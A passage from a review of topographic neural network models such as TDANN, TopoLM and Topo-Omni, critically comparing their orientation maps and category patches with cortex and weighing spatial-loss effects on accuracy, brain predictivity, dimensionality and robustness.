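The wiring-cost argument is about the length of connections, but most of the losses above do not measure that length. They rely instead on the reasoning that neurons with similar responses probably share inputs and targets, so placing them close together should save wire. Lee and DiCarlo say that they approximated wiring cost in this way instead of minimising it, and Rathi and colleagues call smoothness an "efficiently computable proxy".

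The Interactive Topographic Network shows that short connections alone may not produce a map. Its map appeared only when its designers also restricted the connections' signs. Conversely, two groups of neurons may respond alike without being connected, because they receive similar signals from different sources. Placing them side by side would then save no wiring, but a loss based on response similarity would still reward it.

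Convolutional models take the indirect approach partly because they share weights, and the network of Margalit and colleagues has no connections within a layer whose length could be minimised. They therefore checked afterwards whether smoothness had reduced the wiring needed between layers. They showed the network natural images, found the active units in each pair of successive layers, and added imaginary fibres from one sheet to the other until every active unit lay within a set distance of a fibre. Models with a larger spatial weight needed less total fibre length because their active units formed tighter clusters. This supports smoothness as a proxy for short wiring, but the fibres are an estimate and not the connections the model uses.

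If a network trained on a task with a smoothness loss develops a realistic map, that is evidence that smoothness and the task together are enough to produce one. It is weaker evidence that the cortex is smooth because of wiring cost, since retinal waves or local learning rules could make neighbouring neurons alike independently of that cost. Margalit and colleagues leave open whether the developing brain can measure and limit the length of its long fibres, or whether it only makes neighbours respond alike and gets shorter fibres as a result.

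## Comparing model maps with cortical maps

Researchers can test a topographic model by mapping its sheet with the methods neuroscientists use on cortex, then comparing the two maps. Margalit and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using their Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN) and data from both ends of the ventral stream.

### Orientation maps in the TDANN

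The TDANN is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, in which every convolutional layer except the first has its own sheet. The sheet sizes come from human anatomy. The V1 sheet, for example, covers 13 square centimetres, the area of human V1 that responds to the central seven degrees of the visual field. Margalit and colleagues trained five copies on ImageNet from different random starting weights, using the SimCLR task and the relative spatial loss. They give most results as a range across the five. They treated the fourth convolutional layer as V1 and the ninth as VTC, because early layers predict V1 best and later layers predict higher visual areas best.

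To find each unit's preferred orientation, they showed the network striped patterns at eight angles, varying the width, position and colour of the stripes. They then compared pairs of units at different distances on the sheet and calculated a smoothness score:

*S* = (*x*ₘₐₓ − *x*₀) / *x*₀

Here *x*₀ is the average difference in preferred orientation between the nearest pairs, and *x*ₘₐₓ is the largest average difference at any distance. A score of 0 means neighbours are no more alike than other pairs. Macaque V1 scores 0.68, so its *x*₀ is about 60 per cent of its *x*ₘₐₓ.

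To count pinwheels, an algorithm goes around the eight points surrounding each point on the map and adds up the changes in preferred orientation. Around an ordinary point the changes cancel out, but around a pinwheel they add up to a full rotation through all the orientations.

The controls were a task-only network trained without the spatial loss, an untrained network with random weights and random positions, and two self-organizing maps. One map was fitted to hand-picked features such as orientation and colour, and the other to the first layer of AlexNet.

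| | Sharply tuned units | Smoothness of orientation map | Pinwheels per squared column spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| TDANN | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Task-only network | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Untrained network | 1–3% | 0.03–0.04 | 0 |
| Map of hand-picked features | 0% | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Map of AlexNet features | 0% | 0.81–0.86 | 0 |

The TDANN is the only model in the table with both a map about as smooth as the macaque's and a fair number of sharply tuned units. However, the spatial loss worsens the match in sharpness of tuning, where the task-only networks come closer to the macaque. The TDANN also has about 30 per cent fewer pinwheels than the macaque.

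The unit in the last column does not show a larger mismatch, which is in the maps' scale. Column spacing is the distance over which the map returns to the same orientation, about 1 millimetre in the macaque but 3.5 millimetres in the TDANN. The TDANN therefore has fewer than 0.2 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 3.1 in the macaque. Margalit and colleagues attribute this partly to comparing a model of a human brain with a monkey's brain, and they report that a network with more units has more closely spaced columns. The comparison is a fair test of the map's pattern, but the model does not predict the map's scale.

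Some of the smoothness may also come from how the units were placed before training, which used striped patterns much like those in the test. The task-only networks, which differ from the TDANN only in lacking the spatial loss, reach about half its smoothness score. Placement and ordinary training can therefore account for a good part of the smoothness, but they produce very few pinwheels.

The same layer has a map of spatial frequency with a smoothness of 0.38 to 0.54, compared with 0.53 in the macaque. Its colour map is about as smooth as the macaque's. Both self-organizing maps were much too smooth on spatial frequency, at about 0.8, so a model can fail this test by having too much order as well as too little.

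### Category patches in the TDANN

For higher visual cortex, Margalit and colleagues used the five-category localizer and compared the models with the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The task-only and untrained networks had no patches. The TDANN had a few for each category, and neither their number nor their area differed significantly from the human values. With only five networks, the test could have missed a real difference, but it did detect errors in the rival models. The Interactive Topographic Network had more than twice as many patches as people do, and a self-organizing map of AlexNet's last layer had about the right number, but they were too large.

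The ranking of the models is less certain than the TDANN's own result. Margalit and colleagues built their own self-organizing map using the general approach of earlier work, and they acknowledge that an exact copy of the earlier version might have done better.

The arrangement of the patches matches less well. On the overlap scale, where 0.5 means no relation, faces and bodies score 0.63 to 0.71 in the TDANN, very close to the human range. But faces and places score only 0.14 to 0.26, compared with at least 0.40 in people, so they are much further apart in the model than in the human brain. The model also has patches for objects, which the human maps lack. It has a large place patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side, an arrangement that does not occur in people.

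Margalit and colleagues also trained the network on ordinary categorisation instead of SimCLR, with the same spatial loss and spatial weight. The patches disappeared, and the smoothness of the face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09. This is evidence that the patches depend on what the network learns as well as on the spatial loss. Their conclusion that self-supervised learning is critical is too strong as a general rule, because Lee and DiCarlo had already found clusters of face units in a network trained on labels with a different spatial loss. A network trained on labels may need a different loss or a larger spatial weight to form patches.

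The training images also matter, mainly for the later layers. Networks trained on either of two large sets of photographs developed realistic maps in both layers, while those trained on noise or simple artificial patterns developed only the V1-like map. An orientation map can therefore form without natural images, but category patches seem to depend on their content.

### A spatial weight chosen on the benchmarks

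The TDANN's spatial weight of 0.25 was chosen through comparisons with the same cortical data that the network is said to match, so the match is partly a fit rather than a prediction.

Margalit and colleagues reply that many features of cortex appear at about the same weight. Maps are absent at a weight of 0, well organised at intermediate weights and disordered at high ones. The V1-like layer is closest to the macaque in smoothness at 0.1 and in pinwheel density at 0.25. The VTC-like layer is closest to humans at 0.25 in smoothness, number of patches and similarity of category responses. Margalit and colleagues therefore give 0.1 to 0.25 as the range that produces brain-like results.

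This is a reasonable defence, because a single number is hard to tune to fit several unrelated measures. But some of the measures are closely related. A map needs a certain smoothness before it can have patches or pinwheels, so these would tend to appear together in any model. The agreement between V1 and VTC is more informative, since the two comparisons involve different layers, images and species. The proportion of sharply tuned units is an exception, since it is closest to the macaque's when the spatial weight is low.

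A stricter procedure would set the weight from V1 alone and then predict the patches in VTC. The outcome would depend on which V1 measure the researchers chose, because the model best matches V1's smoothness at a weight of 0.1 and its pinwheels at 0.25. Another good check is to keep the weight at 0.25 and compare the model with data that were not used to choose it.

### Maps without shared weights

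The All-TNN of Lu and colleagues, in which every unit has its own weights, develops similar maps without its units first being assigned positions. They trained it to categorise photographs from ecoset, which covers 565 categories that matter to people, and compared it with a convolutional network and an otherwise identical All-TNN trained without the spatial loss.

The All-TNN's first layer developed a smooth orientation map. In its last layer, units that preferred faces, places or tools formed separate smooth regions. Neither control developed such maps, and their category-selective units were scattered across the sheet. Since the All-TNN learned from labels, category clusters can form without self-supervised training.

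In the version published in 2025, Lu and colleagues add that the maps were absent before training, so a smooth map needs visual input as well as the smoothness constraint. The maps formed early and stayed stable while accuracy continued to improve. The researchers compare this with the early maturation of visual cortex in primates, and leave open whether retinal waves could replace the photographs as training input.

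These maps are probably not very surprising in the first layer. The units there take their input directly from the image, so two units with similar weights will prefer similar orientations. Once training has made the units sensitive to edges, a loss that makes neighbouring units' weights similar will almost inevitably produce a smooth orientation map.

Less predictably, units near the centre of the sheet prefer a wide variety of orientations, while those near the edge are much more uniform. Nothing in the architecture or the loss favours the centre. Lu and colleagues suggest that the middle of a photograph usually contains the information needed to name the object, so the network learns varied features there even though this raises the spatial loss. They liken this to cortical magnification, in which V1 has more neurons per degree of the visual field at the centre of gaze than at the periphery.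 The analogy is only partial, because the All-TNN's central units are more varied but not more numerous.

Lu and colleagues compare these maps with cortex mainly by general appearance, without pinwheel or patch counts like those for the TDANN. Their controls give good evidence about what produces the maps, but their comparison with cortex is less precise.

### Nouns, verbs and simulated blurring

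Maps in the language areas are harder to test, because neuroscientists know much less about them. Rathi and colleagues used evidence that some patches of human cortex respond more to verbs and others to nouns. They gave their topographic language model, TopoLM, the same words that volunteers had heard in an fMRI study, and labeled each unit by whether it responded more to verbs or to nouns.

Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's *I*, a statistic that compares the value at each point of a map with the values at neighbouring points. It is close to 1 when neighbours are nearly identical and close to 0 when the values are scattered at random. To imitate fMRI, they also calculated it after blurring the model's activity, so that each simulated voxel combined the responses of several neighbouring units.

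| | Moran's *I* before blurring | Moran's *I* after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human cortex (fMRI) | – | 0.96 |

Blurring the model maps makes sense because the human data are blurred too, but it accounts for much of the apparent match. It raises the score of the control model, which has no spatial loss, from 0.11 to 0.60, higher than TopoLM's score before blurring. TopoLM's lead over the control shrinks from 0.37 to 0.21. The human score of 0.96 comes from a group-level map of effects, and combining people probably smooths it further, so it is not a good estimate of how tightly neurons cluster.

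A deeper problem with Moran's *I* is that it can be high even when the differences in response are no larger than chance. If neighbouring units respond alike, any comparison between two sets of words gives a smooth map. The Topoformer of Binhuraib and colleagues scored higher than TopoLM both before and after blurring, yet only about 11 per cent of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs. When Rathi and colleagues repeated the test with a second set of words, no units did, but Moran's *I* was still about 0.6 before blurring.

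The Topoformer was at some disadvantage in this test. It was trained on much less text than TopoLM. Its spatial constraint also acts only in the attention layers, which mainly relate words to one another, and the test items were only one or two words long. When Rathi and colleagues used whole sentences, they did find clusters in the Topoformer that responded more strongly to language than to strings of made-up words.

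A better test of TopoLM concerns concrete and abstract words. An fMRI study by Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014) found regions that distinguished nouns from verbs when the words were concrete, but not when they were abstract. TopoLM's noun and verb clusters followed the same pattern, with a Moran's *I* of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. The model without the spatial loss scored 0.11 and 0.12. This contrast is much stronger evidence than the clustering alone, because the spatial loss doesn't include concreteness. However, Rathi and colleagues did not have the original brain data, and the fMRI study compared responses in chosen regions without measuring clustering.

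TopoLM matches the brain less well in how its clusters respond to different kinds of language. The human language areas respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words or to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least to lists of invented words. TopoLM's clusters also respond more to real sentences than to invented words, whether in sentences or lists, but no more than to lists of real words. The control without the spatial loss also fails to match the human pattern, which suggests that the mismatch comes from the language model and not from its layout.

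Binhuraib and colleagues tested the Topoformer's map with eight sets of sentences and found clear regions for differences in meaning, such as living versus non-living things, but only weak ones for grammar. They then recorded fMRI from five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the model and in each person's language areas. The two strongest patterns also matched on sentences that had not been used to find them, and both varied smoothly across the model's sheet and across the cortex.

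The calculation does not use the positions of units or voxels, even though the result looks like a match between two maps. Binhuraib and colleagues note that an ordinary transformer also aligns with the brain. The Topoformer adds a way to see the shared pattern on a sheet, where it looks smooth partly because of the model's local connections.

### One sheet for vision, hearing and language

The models described so far each handle either a single sense or language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested vision, hearing and language together in Topo-Omni, their single-sheet model. They compared it with fMRI from six people who watched videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words while listening to stories, speech sounds and arithmetic problems. They used localizers to find clusters in the model that were selective for each visual category.

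AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated each cluster's average response to each of the ten conditions and correlated this response profile with that of the corresponding human region. The correlations were 0.88 for faces, 0.89 for objects, 0.63 for scenes and 0.61 for words. Only the first two were statistically significant, partly because there were just ten conditions. A fifth cluster, for bodies, had a correlation of 0.38, which the published range of 0.61 to 0.89 excludes.

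These profiles do not depend on the map. When AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on the same videos without the spatial loss, its selective units matched the human profiles about as well as Topo-Omni's did. The average rank-based correlation was 0.49 for this control and 0.51 for Topo-Omni.

Topo-Omni and the control had about the same number of selective units, with about the same strength of preference, but the units formed large connected clusters in Topo-Omni and were scattered in the control. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that selectivity comes from the original network and clustering from the spatial loss. For voices, the degree of clustering in Topo-Omni was statistically indistinguishable from that in a brain map based on 218 listeners, while the control's was much lower. The difference between the networks was smaller for language and reasoning, perhaps because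 those tests used text, while the fine-tuning had used video and sound.

Topo-Omni also developed smooth maps of visual field position and sound frequency, but both lack important features of the cortical maps. The visual map has no clear pinwheels, and its preferred positions do not move outwards from one processing stage to the next. Neighbouring units in the sound map prefer similar frequencies, but the map lacks the overall progression from low to high found in human auditory cortex. In *End-to-end Topographic Auditory Models Replicate Signatures of Human Auditory Cortex*, Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) study hearing alone, using topographic networks trained from the start.

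AlKhamissi and colleagues designed the broad layout of Topo-Omni, fixing where the sections for vision, hearing and language lie. They also limited the search for visual regions to the vision section after finding some in the language section too. People also have selective regions outside the visual system. AlKhamissi and colleagues present Topo-Omni as a model of general principles of organisation rather than detailed anatomy. It is not meant to reproduce the exact relative positions of human brain areas or to separate the several face areas.

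### From clusters to their arrangement

A spatial loss should produce clusters of some sort, so finding them mostly confirms that the training worked. Comparing Topo-Omni with its control shows this especially clearly, because the loss changed the layout but barely changed the responses.

The number and size of patches are better evidence than the presence of clusters, because many different sets of patches would give a low loss. The Interactive Topographic Network and the self-organizing map both had clusters, but each had either the wrong number or the wrong size of patches. But patch size probably depends on the spatial weight and the neighbourhood width, both of which the researcher chooses.

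The relative position of patches is harder to tune, because changing the strength of the loss does not specify which categories should be near each other. Categories end up close together only if the network has learned to represent them with similar features, so testing the arrangement of patches also tests what the network has learned.

Few studies have tested the same arrangements. Doshi and Konkle point out that each new method is tested for its own set of signatures. Lee and DiCarlo, for example, looked for face clusters but not for regions that prefer other categories, or for larger divisions by animacy or object size. Recordings from monkeys provide more demanding tests, including patterns that a count of patches would miss. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports that many visual features vary across the same stretch of cortex,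 and that how quickly each one changes depends on the direction in which it varies.

In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran a strong test of arrangement. They kept the TDANN's spatial weight at 0.25 and used images that had not been used to choose it. The images showed three kinds of body part (faces, headless bodies and hands) and three kinds of object. The objects were tools, such as hammers, which can be grasped and used to act on other things; other manipulable objects, such as drinking glasses, which can be grasped but do not normally act on anything; and objects too large to grasp, such as beds. The three groups of objects had similar shapes and orientations, so a difference between them would not simply reflect their outlines.

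Eighteen people saw the images during fMRI. Body parts and objects activated separate areas in ventral cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere. In lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the side of the same hemisphere, the layout instead reflected how the pictured items relate to action. Bodies, hands, tools and manipulable objects activated a sequence of partly overlapping areas there. The hand and tool areas overlapped even though hands and tools look nothing alike, and the overlap covered 45 per cent of the smaller area. Large objects produced no significant area in this region.

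The five TDANNs reproduced the division between body parts and objects but not the action layout. Their overlap score for hands and tools was 0.59, the same as for hands and manipulable objects, so being able to act on things made no difference. The division by animacy was also rather weak on this measure, since body parts and objects had an overlap of 0.51, which means their positions were unrelated. A clean separation would give a score well below 0.5, like the TDANN's score for faces and places.

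The TDANN also lacks a pattern found in ventral cortex, the region it models, so its differences from the brain can't all be explained by lateral cortex lying outside its scope. Cortinovis and colleagues found that, among objects, ventral cortex responded most strongly to large objects, less to manipulable ones and least to tools. The TDANN's most selective object units responded about equally to all three groups.

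The TDANN probably fails to bring hands and tools together on its sheet because it does not represent what they have in common, not because of its spatial loss. Cortinovis and colleagues also tested two ordinary networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise actions in short videos. They compared the similarity of each network's responses to the images with people's ratings of animacy and action. Animacy explained the similarities well in all the networks, including the TDANN, but action was not a significant predictor in any layer of any network.

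Cortinovis and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the missing dimension. The brain might learn to link hands and tools by often seeing them together, or by using tools. Training on action videos did not produce the dimension, perhaps because the labels were too broad. For example, "opening" covered both opening a box and opening one's eyes. The researchers propose training networks in simulated bodies that have to grasp and use objects, which would change the task but not the spatial constraint.

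## Training with and without the constraint

A spatial loss is meant to arrange a network's units, but it may also change what the network learns. To check, researchers train the same network with and without the loss, on the same task and data. They can then attribute any difference between the two networks to the loss, unless the difference is small enough to come from the random starting weights.

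Not every published comparison isolates the constraint in this way. Lu and colleagues compared the All-TNN with two controls, one of which is a convolutional network. That network shares its weights across the image and also lacks the loss, so either feature could explain a difference between it and the All-TNN.

Studies often train few networks, too. Margalit and colleagues trained five per setting, but Rathi and colleagues and Deb and colleagues trained only one, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

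### Task accuracy

The spatial loss made the TDANN less accurate. Margalit and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of its final layer. Median accuracy on ImageNet was 43.9 per cent with the spatial loss and 48.5 per cent without it. All five unconstrained networks beat all five TDANNs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The TDANNs gave about a tenth fewer correct answers, although Margalit and colleagues call the difference slight. Giving the spatial loss more weight shortened the estimated fibres between layers and lowered accuracy further, the trade-off expected from the wiring-cost argument.

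The results for language are mixed. On BLiMP, a test in which a model should prefer the acceptable sentence in each pair, TopoLM scored 0.71 and the same model without the spatial loss scored 0.76. Guessing would score 0.5, so TopoLM's advantage over chance was about a fifth smaller. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, TopoLM scored higher, 0.68 against 0.65. Models receive extra training for each GLUE task, and Rathi and colleagues kept the spatial loss on during this training. They suggest that the loss stopped TopoLM from fitting the training examples too closely. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so either difference could be partly due to chance.

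Both models were trained to predict the next token, and TopoLM was somewhat worse at it. Its average loss on held-out text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the control. The exponential of this loss, called perplexity, is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It was 21.7 for TopoLM and 19.4 for the control.

Deb and colleagues designed TopoLoss to reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the constraint. Accuracy fell by 7 per cent when they applied TopoLoss to all 19 convolutional layers in the blocks of a ResNet-18, and by 3 per cent when they applied it in only eight places, similar to those where the TDANN has its sheets. They gave the TDANN's drop as 5 or 6 per cent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the TDANN learned without labels, whereas the TopoNets used them. At the highest spatial weight, 50, the TopoNet's accuracy fell by 25 per cent.

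A larger network can make up for the lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with a spatial weight of 1 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which has less than half as many parameters. In the language models, a higher spatial weight generally lowered BLiMP scores slightly, and the drop did not seem to grow when Deb and colleagues increased the training text from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens.

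Truong and Hasson, in *Beyond topography* (2026), ran the largest set of matched comparisons, though with small networks. They applied the spatial loss to one layer of 121 units near the end of a convolutional network, using two image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories). For each image set, they trained sixty networks with a loss on weights (ten at each of six strengths), another sixty with a loss on responses, and ten controls. The stronger constraints lowered accuracy by up to 2 per cent, with larger drops under the loss on weights. On MNIST, weak constraints raised accuracy slightly.

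They then tested a larger network, a ResNet-34 already trained to classify ImageNet. They added a sheet of 256 units near the end and continued training on 100 categories, with five networks per condition. Accuracy was 89.2 per cent for the controls and between 88.9 and 89.3 per cent for the constrained networks. The constrained networks took longer to train, reaching their best validation loss after an average of 34 to 43 passes through the images, compared with 28 for the controls.

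AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise found no measurable cost in Topo-Omni, and *TDSNNs* reports no loss of ImageNet accuracy in its spiking networks.

The loss in performance therefore seems to depend on how much of the network the constraint covers and when in training it is introduced. The TDANN learned from scratch with a spatial loss on nearly every layer, and its accuracy fell noticeably. The ResNet-34 had only one constrained layer and had already learned good features. Topo-Omni also started from a trained model, and its task loss directly protected its performance. The TopoNets fit this pattern too, since constraining fewer layers reduced accuracy less. But no study has varied the number of layers and the timing separately in one network.

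### Predicting brain responses

Adding a spatial loss to a network's training hardly changes its linear predictivity. When Margalit and colleagues used regression to predict neurons' responses in macaque IT, the TDANN did about as well as networks without the constraint. Rathi and colleagues predicted human brain responses to language in four datasets. The average correlation was 0.78 for TopoLM and 0.80 for the control, though TopoLM did better on some datasets. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no significant difference between Topo-Omni and the control in 11 of 12 brain regions.

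Deb and colleagues present their TopoNets as better at predicting neural responses than earlier topographic models. Their main table compares a ResNet-18 with a spatial weight of 10 only with the TDANN, and the TopoNet wins in all four visual areas. The appendix gives scores for the same ResNet-18 without TopoLoss, which make a better comparison:

| Spatial weight | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
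| 0 (no TopoLoss) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| TDANN | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

(The published table labels the fourth row 0.5 as well, but its position and the list of trained models imply 5.)

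At a weight of 10, TopoLoss raised the V4 score by 0.06, lowered the IT score by 0.02 and left V2 unchanged. The V2 score varies between 0.18 and 0.30 with no relation to the spatial weight, which gives a sense of the noise. Only V4 has a steady trend. Its score averages linear predictivity for monkey recordings and an RSA score for fMRI, so the table does not show which improved. These scores are evidence that TopoNets match the brain better than the TDANN, but not that topography makes a ResNet-18 more brain-like.

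Al-Tahan and colleagues report a more favourable result for hearing. Their topographic networks matched auditory cortex best at an intermediate strength of the constraint.

The constraint makes a larger difference when the comparison is stricter. When Margalit and colleagues used one-to-one mapping to human VTC, the TDANN had substantially higher correlations than the unconstrained networks. Its correlation peaked at a spatial weight of 0.25, the value they had already chosen by comparing maps. Deb and colleagues used the same mapping and obtained correlations of 0.60 for a ResNet-18 and 0.63 for a ResNet-50, but they compare these only with the TDANN's 0.54.

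The TDANN also scored higher on RSA, by a smaller margin. Margalit and colleagues measured how similar the responses to five categories were to one another, in each model and in people, and compared the results using a rank correlation. The correlation with people was 0.69 to 0.73 for the TDANN and 0.65 to 0.68 for the networks without the spatial loss, while people compared with one another scored 0.72 to 0.75. The TDANN therefore matched people almost as well as they matched one another, although five categories give only ten pairs to compare.

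Margalit and colleagues suggest that linear regression is too permissive to detect what the constraint changed, because it can combine units to compensate for a poor match between single units and neurons. The spatial loss may therefore have changed how the network divides features among its units, with little effect on the features that combinations of units can express.

However, the two tests also differed in their data, with the regression using neurons in monkeys and the one-to-one mapping using voxels in people. A voxel measures a local average, and a unit that resembles its neighbours also resembles their average, so a smooth network might match voxels better even if its units were no more like real neurons. Pairing the TDANN's units with single neurons in IT would help separate the effect of the mapping from the effect of the data.

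### Effective dimensionality

Margalit and colleagues looked for an explanation of the better one-to-one match in the TDANN's effective dimensionality, which measures how many independent directions a set of responses uses. An analyst shows the network many images and applies principal component analysis, which finds the independent directions along which the responses vary. Each direction has an eigenvalue *λ*, the variance of the responses along it. Effective dimensionality is

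ED = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

If four directions each have an eigenvalue of 4, then ED = 16²/64 = 4, because the responses vary equally along all four. If the eigenvalues are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total variance is still 16, but ED = 16²/172, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

A spatial loss should lower this number, since units that respond alike do not vary independently. Margalit and colleagues measured it with about 10,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. In the VTC-like layer, the average was 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it. The average for human VTC was 16.7, so the spatial loss brought the network closer to the human value but slightly overshot it. The older absolute loss overshot much more, to 6.5.

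The training task affected effective dimensionality even more than the spatial loss did. Networks trained on category labels had an effective dimensionality of 76.8 without the spatial loss, nearly three times that of the self-supervised networks, and still had 42.7 with it. Their higher dimensionality may partly explain why they developed no category patches when trained with the spatial loss.

The human value is a rough target because its measurement has two sources of error that don't affect a network's units. Averaging thousands of neurons into a voxel hides differences between them, which should lower the measured dimensionality, while scanner noise should raise it.

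Deb and colleagues also consider whether topographic networks might have simpler representations only because they have learned less, since they are usually less accurate than their controls. In both their ResNets and their language models, effective dimensionality was significantly related to the smoothness of the maps but not to accuracy, and the difference between the two relationships was also significant. They conclude that topography causes the reduction in dimensionality.

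That conclusion is plausible, but the test covers only about ten vision networks and nine language models, and each group mixes two architectures. A non-significant correlation among so few networks does not rule out an effect of accuracy. One family of language models is also an exception at low spatial weights, since its effective dimensionality rose between the control and a weight of 1 and fell only at weights of 5 and above. A more direct test would stop training an unconstrained network when it reached the accuracy of a topographic one, then compare the two.

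Researchers also disagree about whether low dimensionality makes a network a better model of the brain. Margalit and colleagues cite evidence that standard networks have higher dimensionality than macaque V1 and that networks with lower dimensionality predict neural responses better. But in 2024, Elmoznino and Bonner compared many networks and found that those with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict cortical responses to new images better. Deb and colleagues cite Elmoznino and Bonner to support the claim that lower dimensionality goes with better prediction, which is the reverse of what they found.

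Both results could be correct, because they rely on partly different measures. Elmoznino and Bonner scored networks by regression, which benefits from many different directions to combine. The TDANN's advantage appears in one-to-one mapping, where extra directions help only if single units line up with them.

The TDANN is evidence against a simple causal reading of Elmoznino and Bonner's result. The spatial loss halved its effective dimensionality, but its linear predictivity stayed about the same. One reason may be that effective dimensionality depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the example with eigenvalues of 13, 1, 1 and 1, effective dimensionality is only 1.5, but a regression can still use all four directions by giving the weak ones larger weights. A low value therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost information.

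Truong and Hasson found a case of this in their ResNet-34 experiment. They calculated effective dimensionality from the raw responses, and again after scaling each image's responses to the same overall size.

| Condition | Spatial weight | ED, raw responses | ED, scaled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Loss on responses | 0.3 | 1.0 | 49.2 |
| Loss on responses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 44.3 |
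| Loss on weights | 0.3 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Loss on weights | 1.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

The networks trained with a loss on responses appear, from their raw responses, to have collapsed to a single dimension, even though they classified 100 categories as accurately as the controls. Nearly all their units rose and fell together from image to image. This common signal reduced the spatial loss by making neighbouring units highly correlated, but it carried little information about the category. Scaling removes it and restores most of the missing dimensions. When Truong and Hasson gave the scaled responses to the trained classifier, accuracy dropped by only about 2 per cent. Scaling made almost no difference to the networks trained with a loss on weights, which shows that this loss did compress the representation.

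The TDANN also has a loss on responses, so its low dimensionality could have the same cause. This is less likely, because the TDANN's relative loss rewards only a decrease in correlation with distance. A signal shared equally by all the units raises correlations everywhere, which the relative loss neither rewards nor penalises. Such a signal could therefore still arise, and repeating the measurement with scaled responses would be an easy check.

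In the small networks, a spatial loss didn't always lower effective dimensionality. On MNIST, effective dimensionality fell steadily as the spatial weight rose. On CIFAR-10, it fell among images of the same category but not across the whole set, where the loss on weights gave a higher value than the control at two spatial weights.

The ResNet-34 experiment also shows that a loss on one layer can change the layers before it. Truong and Hasson used RSA to compare each network's final features below the added sheet with those of the original pre-trained network. The correlation was 0.57 for the controls, which had changed only because of the new task, 0.55 to 0.57 with the loss on weights, and 0.41 to 0.43 with the loss on responses. Accuracy was nearly identical in all these networks, so a spatial loss can substantially change what a network represents with little effect on how well it does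 its task.

### Noise and adversarial images

Truong and Hasson tested whether overlapping units make a network more robust by adding random noise to the weights between the topographic layer and the classifier. On MNIST, accuracy fell by at most about 5 per cent in networks trained with a loss on weights, and by up to 20 per cent in those trained with a loss on responses. Networks trained with the loss on weights also lost less accuracy than unconstrained networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and in the ResNet-34, and this was the most consistent benefit in the study.

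They also tested the networks on images with white noise, pink noise (which is stronger in coarse patterns than in fine ones), or "salt-and-pepper" noise (which turns random pixels black or white). In the small networks, the loss on responses usually gave the smallest drop in accuracy. But for each kind and level of noise, the summary compares the best of six spatial weights for each loss with a single control condition, so the topographic results are selected from twelve settings and the control result from only one. The summary also measures the drop from each network's own starting accuracy, which favours networks that started with lower accuracy.

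In the ResNet-34, the topographic networks were more robust to white noise, pink noise and a disc covering the centre of the image. With salt-and-pepper noise, the controls did best at four of the five noise levels. So the benefit depends on the type of damage, and nobody has explained why salt-and-pepper noise differs.

The effect was largest for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Truong and Hasson used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes each pixel in that direction by the same small amount *ε*. They applied it to 100 typical images, one from each category, with *ε* up to 16/255 of the full brightness range.

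In the controls, 25 per cent of the images kept their label at every value of *ε*. With the loss on responses, the figure was 29 per cent at the lower spatial weight and 36 per cent at the higher one. With the loss on weights, the figures were 40 and 50 per cent respectively.

This is a real difference between networks with the same accuracy, but the attack is weak. It takes a single step, and it can fail just because it calculates a poor direction. Attacks that recalculate the direction over many small steps usually fool ordinary networks on nearly every image, whereas this one failed on a quarter of the images even in the controls. When it succeeded, it needed a change of only about 1/255 in every condition, so the constrained networks were no harder to fool on those images. A multi-step attack would show whether the networks could resist a stronger attack on the other images. The typical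 images were also easy ones, which all the networks classified almost perfectly before the attack.

Truong and Hasson's second kind of attack built images from scratch to make the network assign high confidence to a chosen category. It succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in every condition, so its success rate differed little between them.

Lower dimensionality can't fully explain robustness. On CIFAR-10, some of the constrained networks were more robust than the controls even though their overall effective dimensionality was higher. The explanation is popular because a compressed representation leaves fewer directions for noise to act on, and it fits the ResNet-34 results, where the loss on weights gave both the most compressed representation and the most protection against adversarial images.

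### Pruning, compression and energy

If a topographic network is more compact, it should also lose less accuracy when some of its weights are removed. Deb and colleagues pruned each network by setting an increasing share of its smallest weights to zero. Accuracy fell in all the networks, but less in the TopoNets than in the controls. This was true for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a language model with 125 million weights.

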